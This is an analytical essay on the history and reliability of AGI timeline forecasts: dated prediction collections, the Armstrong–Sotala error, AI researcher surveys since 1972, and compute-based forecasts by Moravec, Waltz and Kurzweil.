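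The test could pass a machine that isn't an AGI and fail one that is. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. A machine could also do every ordinary job without ever solving quantum gravity. And any language model can produce a story about why it chose a problem, so a judge would need a way to check whether the story was true.

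A first candidate appeared fourteen months later. On November 25, 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped develop several of its calculations and proofs over months of work, and that physicists disagree about whether the theory holds up. Even if it does, the paper wouldn't pass the test Deutsch accepted, because its sole author is a human physicist, whom the model helped with the calculations and proofs.

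## Collections of dated public predictions

The best-known collection of public predictions about AI began when the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for them. They found 257, going back to 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined the 95 that included a date for human-level AI. They reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts' predictions, and the same as predictions that had already failed. The part about experts came from misreading a spreadsheet column, but people still repeat the finding.

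### Turning statements into years

Many of the 257 predictions gave no arrival date. Some were about what would follow if AI arrived, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI was cheap to run and easy to copy. Others were proposals for building it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, or arguments that it was impossible.

The 95 dated predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" year. *AI timeline prediction data* gives his rules along with the data. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the middle expert's date, so the 1972 survey of researchers counted as one prediction. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, because the collection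 had about as many predictions of one kind as of the other.

These rules give odd results for very uncertain forecasts. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range from 1982 to 2477. A reader can learn almost nothing about McCarthy's view from the midpoint, 2229. Armstrong also had to make judgment calls about vague wording. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away.

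The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is AI Impacts' edited version of the collection. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the Singularity Institute's later name.) AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed surveys, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and predictions made within ten years of an earlier one by the same person. It also added a few that the search had missed, and ended up with 65 predictions.

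AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong's rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people probably mean much the same by them. It recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. The median was 2037 on this measure and 2030 under Armstrong's rules. The group admits that its measure is also flawed, because it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000.

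Armstrong invited other people to make their own estimates from a copy of the data that left out his estimates. One of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. In 2012 he no longer stood by that date.

### What Armstrong and Sotala reported

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. In 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%), AI was expected to arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Graphs of the time between each prediction and its expected date were almost identical for the two groups, and much the same for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

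From this, Armstrong and Sotala inferred that experts and non-experts might be choosing their dates through similar psychological processes, and that recent predictions could well contain the same errors as the failed ones. They recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AGI date.

They also found that the supposed experts often disagreed by 50 years. If two forecasts are 50 years apart, at least one will be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AGI arrives. This is a good reason to distrust any single predicted date, regardless of who counts as an expert.

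### When experts do well

Psychologists' research on when expertise works had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect experts to do badly. Experts do best on repetitive tasks with fairly predictable problems that they can split into parts and analyze objectively. They do worst on unique problems that they can judge only subjectively.

Feedback is especially important. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain sees the result the next day and can adjust over hundreds of forecasts, whereas someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2040 still has no result to learn from. The only condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list that clearly favored AGI forecasters was that people expect and tolerate some errors.

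To improve these conditions, Armstrong and Sotala suggested breaking the problem into parts, building a model and checking it against available data, or making interim predictions that come due sooner. In some fields, simple models based on experts' own criteria outperform the experts. A few forecasters in the collection had used such methods, but surprisingly many had not. Armstrong and Sotala named I. J. Good's 1962 forecast and Armstrong's 2007 forecast as examples based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

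This argument gives a good reason to expect large errors, and it doesn't depend on the misread column. But it doesn't show whether the predictions will be too early or too late.

Armstrong and Sotala went further and argued that when many experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their insights can't come from that training. This seems too strong. Doctors often disagree about difficult cases, but as a group they can do much better than people with no medical training. To find out whether AI experts have a similar advantage, one would have to compare their predictions with those of non-experts.

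### Labor and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, and "insight", meaning unexpected new ideas. People can predict the results of grind fairly well. For example, announced release dates for video games are often too early but rarely wildly wrong, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict, so a forecaster who treats AGI as grind has to show that it needs no new ideas. They thought that few forecasters had done so, and that the most convincing case came from people who proposed to copy a human brain.

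Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They asked how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove it, and noted that mathematicians seldom predict when major problems will be solved. They thought the hypothesis's age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close.

Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came 14 years later, on November 20, 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that it was correct. By then people were publishing forecasts for such results, but they expected this one much later. Around November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the platform's estimate was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement. Because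 many users don't update their forecasts, he thinks their real expectations were somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

The example supports Armstrong and Sotala's claim that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. But these forecasters expected the result much too late, unlike Simon and Minsky, whose predictions were too early. The example is also fairer than most, since Armstrong and Sotala chose it long before anyone knew the outcome.

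A forecaster in 2012 could have given a probability instead of a date. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a list of conjectures from Wikipedia to estimate how long they stay open. The results fit a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about half of the conjectures still open at any time get resolved over the next 117 years. On that basis, the chance of a proof between 2012 and 2026 was

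1 − 2^(−14/117) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If the chance of a proof really is the same every year, a conjecture's age doesn't affect how much longer it will last, although one that has survived for 150 years may also be harder than most. The estimate is rough because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone eventually solved.

Assuming a constant rate also means assuming that mathematicians will keep working in much the same way, but AI has changed how they work. Alpöge wrote that he had set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". If machines can supply ideas like these, insight will depend partly on how much computing power people use on a problem, and the distinction between grind and insight will be less sharp than it was in 2012.

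Armstrong and Sotala's other example was the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, a real-money prediction market's odds that someone would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

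### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people suspect that forecasters predict AGI will arrive in time to save them from death. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine stated this suspicion as a law and named it after MIT researcher Pattie Maes and journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed the habit. According to *The Maes-Garreau Point*, most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Minsky's 1961 remark that machines may surpass us "within our lifetime" is a good example.

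Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower version of the law, which says that people predict AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false.

This count is hard to interpret by itself, because some dates would fall in that ten-year window by chance. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a different version of the law from the one Kelly wrote. A 35-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years fits Kelly's version but not theirs.

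AI Impacts used a better test, comparing forecasters' ages with how many years away they predicted AI to be. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20. The correlation between age and predicted time was −0.017, practically zero. This is good evidence against the end-of-life version. It is also some evidence against Kelly's version, since an older person has fewer years left for a prediction to fall within.

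### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had eight columns for how each forecaster reached a date, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions.

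The "expert authority" column had marks for exactly 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and none for 33 others. Sotala thought someone must have read the column as "is an expert", and he and Armstrong agreed that their finding was based on an error.

The original comparison had therefore mixed up experts and non-experts. It counted Marcus Hutter, who devised the AIXI equation, as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey the robot, as an expert. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Good and two others were in both groups because they had made several predictions and reached them in different ways. Grace found about ten obviously doubtful entries, and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons.

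The comparison happened to show that predictions based on expert authority look much like the others. This didn't surprise Grace, since Kurzweil predicts about the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

Grace's article includes a new analysis by Armstrong that sorts forecasters by the work they did. It classifies those who work specifically on general intelligence as AGI researchers and everyone else in the field as AI researchers.

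| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded that AGI researchers and futurists were optimistic and the "others" were pessimistic. He thought every group except the "others" still tended to favor dates 10 to 25 years away. This tendency is clear for AGI researchers and futurists, but much less so for AI researchers, who chose dates more than 75 years away almost as often.

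Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so a single person could change the share for "others" by more than 12 percentage points. Even the gap between 54% and 27% could be due to chance. If AGI and AI researchers were equally likely to choose 10 to 25 years, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 11% of the time.

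AI Impacts' own figures show much the same pattern, though. Among predictions since 2000, the median date was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for AI researchers and 2101 for the six "others". The groups seem to differ, but not simply by expertise, because AI researchers fell between the futurists and the "others". AGI researchers may have known more than other AI researchers, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was near. We can't tell which from the collection, because nobody yet knows the right date.

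The withdrawn finding is still cited. In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues wrote that an analysis of 95 predictions had found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They cited a 2015 edition of the paper, published before Grace found the error, and used it to support rating specific AGI dates as a weak signal. That rating is still reasonable, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, but the claim about experts should be dropped.

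### Failed predictions and the twenty-year habit

Grace's correction did not change the comparison with failed predictions, but that comparison is affected by censoring, since only predictions of early dates could already have failed. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away, and one made in 2005 only if its date was less than seven years away.

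The failed predictions therefore had to be fairly short-range. Their similarity to the other predictions shows that many of those were fairly short-range too, but not that they will also fail. A prediction of "20 years" made in 1960 had failed by 1980, but the same prediction made in 2010 could still come true, and its date of 2030 is close to what Metaculus users expected in late 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala thought their data gave some support to the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. A common explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important without the risk of being proved wrong during their career. The explanation doesn't fit younger researchers very well, since someone who says "20 years" at 35 will be only 55 at the predicted date.

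To show that the predicted date of AI keeps receding, one would need predictions from different decades that all place it about the same number of years away. A single cluster around 20 years could also come from careful forecasting. If good evidence in 2010 had pointed to 2030, careful forecasters would have said "20 years" then and "10 years" in 2020. AI Impacts compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones and found that both groups placed AI a similar number of years away. For any given number of years, the shares of people in each group who expected AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points. This fits the idea of a receding date fairly well, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for the distance to change.

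The six predictions from before 1980 fit less well, because all of them looked ahead less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only once in 64 times (1.6%). The first forecasters seem to have been more optimistic than later ones, so the expected wait did get longer at some point.

Armstrong's midpoint rule may also have added to the cluster. If he read "within forty years" as a range, the rule made it a prediction of 20 years.

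### Who made the predictions

The collection also covers a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the original search, later sorted AI Impacts' 65 predictions by source. Only five were from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, most of whom discussed topics such as the technological singularity on the same mailing lists. A further 23 came from one series of interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up about 70% of the collection.

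Kruel's interviewees were a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, a historian, a neurobiologist and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But they all answered at about the same time, so more than a third of the predictions come from a period of roughly two years. If many of these people expected AI around 2030, that alone would produce a cluster at about 20 years. The cluster would reflect what people thought in 2011 and would not be evidence of a habit that had lasted since the 1950s.

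The record also has a long gap. Muehlhauser counted only three predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where machines would match the brain. The collection therefore can't show what most researchers expected during the expert-systems boom.

The way people searched for predictions may explain some of this. The Singularity Institute had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the institute's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists. The institute's contractors would naturally have found predictions from these circles first. Muehlhauser thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different ones. He came across several predictions that the collection had missed, and warned that much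 of it relied on secondhand accounts, which he had often found to differ from the originals.

AI Impacts also checked for a selection effect by comparing the collection with surveys of similar groups. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The overall difference was around ten years. In a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, for example, the median answer was 2040, while the median for AGI researchers' public statements was 2033. The difference is consistent with people who hold surprising views being more eager to publish them. The groups were only roughly matched, but the real difference may be larger, because the two sources may not report the same kind of date. Survey respondents often gave the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of existing, whereas someone making a public statement may have named a later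 year that happened to be under discussion.

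## Surveys of AI researchers since 1972

Most researchers never publish a date for AGI, but surveys reach some of them. Surveys also collect distant dates along with near ones, so a later reader can work out what share of the forecasts have failed and what share are still open. Collections of public statements can't provide those figures, because nobody knows how many people held a view but didn't publish it.

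### Michie's respondents

Donald Michie, the Edinburgh researcher who would soon defend AI against Lighthill, ran the earliest known survey in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. (Rounding makes the shares add up to 101%.)

The first two groups' predictions were too early, since their latest dates were 1992 and 2022. The third and largest group predicted a date after 2022 and may still be right.

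These answers are much more cautious than Simon's and Minsky's forecasts. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) fairly describes Michie's respondents as "not especially optimistic", since nearly three-quarters of them thought human-level AI would take more than 20 years. Michie's respondents outnumber the pre-1980 public predictions in AI Impacts' collection by eleven to one, so a history based on public predictions misses most of what computer scientists thought.

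Even so, 59% of the answers have turned out too early. If the middle group's dates fell evenly between 1992 and 2022, the median date was about 2014, 42 years after the survey, and 54 years have already passed. The typical respondent was too optimistic, but by much less than Simon, who in 1960 allowed 20 years for something that still hasn't happened after 66.

### The modern series

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and the title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey remains the usual source for forecast dates, and Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey in early 2026.

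Polls before 2016 were smaller and leaned on people who already took AGI seriously. Organizers questioned attendees at AGI conferences in 2009 and 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the best known of these polls, in which respondents gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own specialty had come during their careers. An answer of "a tenth, in 20 years" implies another 180 years at the same pace, although the researcher might never have named such a distant date if asked directly.

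The table shows the year by which each group thought there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist. In the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and others estimated when "full automation of labor" would.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI or similar | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | Attendees | 2040 | – |
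| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, many from AGI conferences | 2040–2050 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates jumped later in 2016, but this probably says more about the respondents than about any loss of confidence. The two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, are the main meetings for machine learning in general, and most of their authors don't work on AGI. (The 2022 figure also comes in two versions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first put it at 2059, and the 2023 paper implies 2060.)

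*Forecasting AI Progress* checked whether respondents had changed their minds by recontacting everyone from the 2016 survey in 2019, which yielded 49 matched pairs of answers. The group's date for HLMI had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. This shift was in the opposite direction from the later trend and, with so few people, was not statistically significant.

The change in the forecast from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey is based on far more answers. The questions hardly changed. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, so some of the change could come from having different respondents.

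The joke that AGI is always the same distance away fits the 1972 and 2016 surveys, but not those of 2022 and 2023. The median wait was about 42 years in 1972 and 45 in 2016, so the expected date receded about as fast as time passed. (The two surveys used different definitions and drew on different kinds of researchers, so the match is partly luck.) The wait then fell to about 38 years in 2022 and 24 in 2023, which suggests that researchers were not just repeating a comfortable number.

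### Two questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 medians for HLMI and full automation are hard to reconcile. Both questions set the same standard, but the one about full automation applies it to occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey.

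No one contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the gap must come from the difference between the questions, not from one group being more skeptical than the other.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander notes that the question about full automation came at the end of a list of questions about particular occupations. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs reminds people of everything that would have to go right. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind employers and customers, even though the instructions said to ignore adoption. The gap between the two forecasts is much smaller at the early end than in the middle, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

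A second wording effect depends on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Researchers can be asked "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?" or "What is the chance in 20 years?", and their answers to the two are inconsistent. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, people asked for the year gave waits 57% shorter than people asked for the probability, so a wait of 40 years under the second wording would be about 17 under the first.

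Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled view and came up with one on the spot, which fits these results well. Many of them build vision systems or robot arms and may never have thought about when machines would do everything. The 2047 date therefore deserves little weight. A newspaper could have reported 2116 as the experts' opinion with about as much justification, and AI Impacts itself called its 2022 headline figure biased because it left out the answers about full automation.

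Changes between surveys should be more reliable than the dates themselves, since a wording that pushes answers later will do so in every wave. In 2023, the median date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation had moved 26 years later while the date for HLMI hardly moved, so changes in the full automation answers are noisy too.

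### How the milestone forecasts have fared

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but AI Impacts also asked respondents about 32 narrower achievements. Alexander graded those forecasts in 2023, using the median year by which respondents gave each achievement a 50% chance. The table shows a selection and adds later results in mathematics.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
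| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
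| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, the experts were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The respondents picked the right year for the essay milestone, even though OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until three years after the forecast.

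The count of six milestones that arrived ahead of the 2016 forecasts may be too high. Alexander's first table gives 2021 as the year machines could build a 3D model from a video, and 2022 as the year they could transcribe varied accents as well as a person. His tables for the 2022 survey mark both as still not achieved. If the later tables are right, only four milestones arrived early.

The larger problem is that Alexander could grade only milestones that had been reached or were due by 2023, so he could not have seen the 2016 survey's biggest errors. By the end of 2026, 28 of the survey's 32 dates have passed. The other four are for the tasks that the experts thought hardest, and two of those, both in mathematics, have already been achieved. In late 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, about 26 years ahead of the forecast. Claude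 and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in November 2026, came 40 years before the experts expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top journals. A strict judge could object that a mathematician chose the problem and the starting approach, but that is unlikely to account for a 40-year error.

He found the 2022 forecasts much worse. Nine milestones had arrived before their predicted dates and none after, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts sent the survey, including the poker result from 2019. ChatGPT then met five more about three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

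The score of nine to nothing overstates the failure. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, for Angry Birds, so in 2023 a milestone could arrive early but none could yet be late. Only forecasts that had proved too late could be scored. This censoring doesn't explain why respondents thought eight of these results so unlikely. It also doesn't excuse the 15-year forecast for research mathematics, which gave 2037 and was at least 11 years too late.

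The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which machines would master different tasks. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry about 45 years before producing publishable mathematics. I. J. Good made a similar mistake when he planned to start with a mechanical lizard. For the 2022 survey, Alexander put the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A panel like this can be right on average because its errors cancel, and still be no help in predicting which jobs machines will do first.

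One reason may be that respondents like round numbers. Of the 32 median dates, 15 were exactly ten years away in the 2016 survey and 16 were exactly five years away in the 2022 survey. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the year. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, no date would have moved. The median shift was three years.

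Researchers did come to expect faster progress in language, though. The 2016 respondents expected an AI-written bestseller in 2046 by Alexander's figures, while *Forecasting AI Progress*, which combined the answers differently, gives 2059. The forecast was 2034 in the 2019 survey and 2032 in the 2022 survey.

### Who answers, and whether they are the right people

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't respond. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

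AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds reasonably well to the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that it would ask about danger. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else, 5%.

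That reply is mostly about risk, and non-response could also bias timelines. The limited evidence suggests that the missing answers would make the dates earlier. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did, and they were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond in 2023. In the 2019 survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the big AI companies. A survey that underrepresents those companies may therefore produce later dates. Both effects look small beside the 69-year effect of question wording.

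AI researchers may not be the right people to ask. They know how current systems work, but the 2022 milestones suggest that many didn't know what systems in neighboring specialties could already do. A computer-vision researcher, for example, has no particular reason to follow poker programs. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis. It defends them by arguing that governments have to act on somebody's guess, and that guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

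Other panels give quite different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts' median date for AGI was 2050, counting AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise. They were predicting AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, a target that excludes physical tasks such as laundry and so should be reached sooner than HLMI. They had also volunteered for an exercise about AI progress, much as the 2009 conference-goers had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI.

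## Forecasts calculated from computing power

Most people who answer surveys about AGI seem to come up with a date on the spot. A few forecasters have tried to calculate one. They estimate how much computation AGI would need and how fast the available computation is growing, and then solve for the year in which there will be enough. If today's machines fall short by a factor of *G*, and the available computation multiplies by *r* every year, the wait in years is

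t = log G / log r

For example, if computers are a million times too weak and their power doubles every year, the wait is about 20 years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, errors in the estimated requirement have little effect. If the true gap is ten million, the wait is only about three years longer. Errors in the growth rate matter much more because they compound. If power grows by 50% a year instead of the assumed 100%, the wait is 34 years.

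The simplest version of the calculation leaves out software. Anyone who reads the result as a date for AGI assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is, with no delay from missing insights.

### Moravec and Waltz

Hans Moravec came to this method out of frustration with the laboratory computer he used as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s. He worked on computer vision, and the machine was far too slow for even simple tasks. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough for AI and that the missing part was theory.

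In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec estimated that human vision performs about a thousand simple operations on each image and handles ten images a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times (10,000 × 160) too slow to match human vision. Moravec thought that engineers could make computers about a million times faster in ten years.

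He kept revising the forecast, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how.

| Forecast made | Brain's power, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
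| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved later mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. He had found in 1974 that transistors were getting 100 times cheaper every decade. At that rate, cutting the budget from $3 billion to $1,000 adds about 32 years, and raising the estimate of the brain's computing power 100-fold adds another ten, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026. Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to spend billions of dollars on AI, which companies now do.

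The hardware trend that Moravec graphed in 1997 held up well. It implied a price of about $1 for a billion calculations per second by 2015, and Grace (2015) estimated the actual price at $3.

The estimate of the brain's computing power was much shakier. Moravec (1998) reasoned in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that a computer needs a billion operations a second to match the retina, and that the brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. His figure from the 1980s was 10¹³ because he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations a second. This matched the human brain by Moravec's earlier figure, but nobody had a program that could make the machine think.

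In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, David Waltz (1988) started from his employer's Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. Five Connection Machines would cost $20 million and fall short of the brain's computing power by a factor of four million. If computing power grew a thousandfold every decade, as a US defense program intended, the gap would close in about 22 years, and Waltz gave 2012 as the date. Enough memory to match the brain would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988. Memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate it would cost $20 million after thirty years, or around 2017.

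Waltz gave 2017 as the date only for the hardware, which he thought might be the easiest part. He thought understanding the mind and engineering the software would probably take until "well beyond 2017", and the finished machine might then need twenty years to learn what an adult knows. He also saw that hand-written programs would never be enough and that the system would have to learn much of its own structure.

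Waltz's figure for the brain, taken from the computer scientist Jack Schwartz, works out at about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits a second. That is some 70,000 times Moravec's estimate from the same period, even if one of Moravec's operations handles 100 bits. If computing power grows a thousandfold per decade, a gap of that size moves the forecast date by only 16 years.

### Kurzweil's graded predictions

Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every 18 months since the start of the twentieth century, through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and would continue to do so for decades. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* used such trends to predict life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of the predictions are about products and habits, not AGI, but the dates for many of them have passed.

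Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", while 46% were "false" or "weakly false". *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself had counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another.

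Some of this disagreement comes from how predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The graders treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The second seems too easy to deserve a point. On the other hand, if three statements depend on a fourth that is false, the forecaster loses four points for one mistake.

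The predictions for 2019 were much less accurate. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers graded. According to Slashdot, the volunteers judged 12% true, another 12% weakly true, and more than half plainly false. They were unanimous on only five, all judged false and most about virtual reality. One reader of the earlier audit thought Kurzweil had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation apps, than on hardware, where he expected carbon nanotube chips.

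Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive for predictions this specific. They may be right, but nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to predict the same things, so we can't tell how much Kurzweil's growth curves helped him. His self-assessment was clearly poor. The audits also show that a correct trend in computing power is little help in predicting which products people will be using in a given year.

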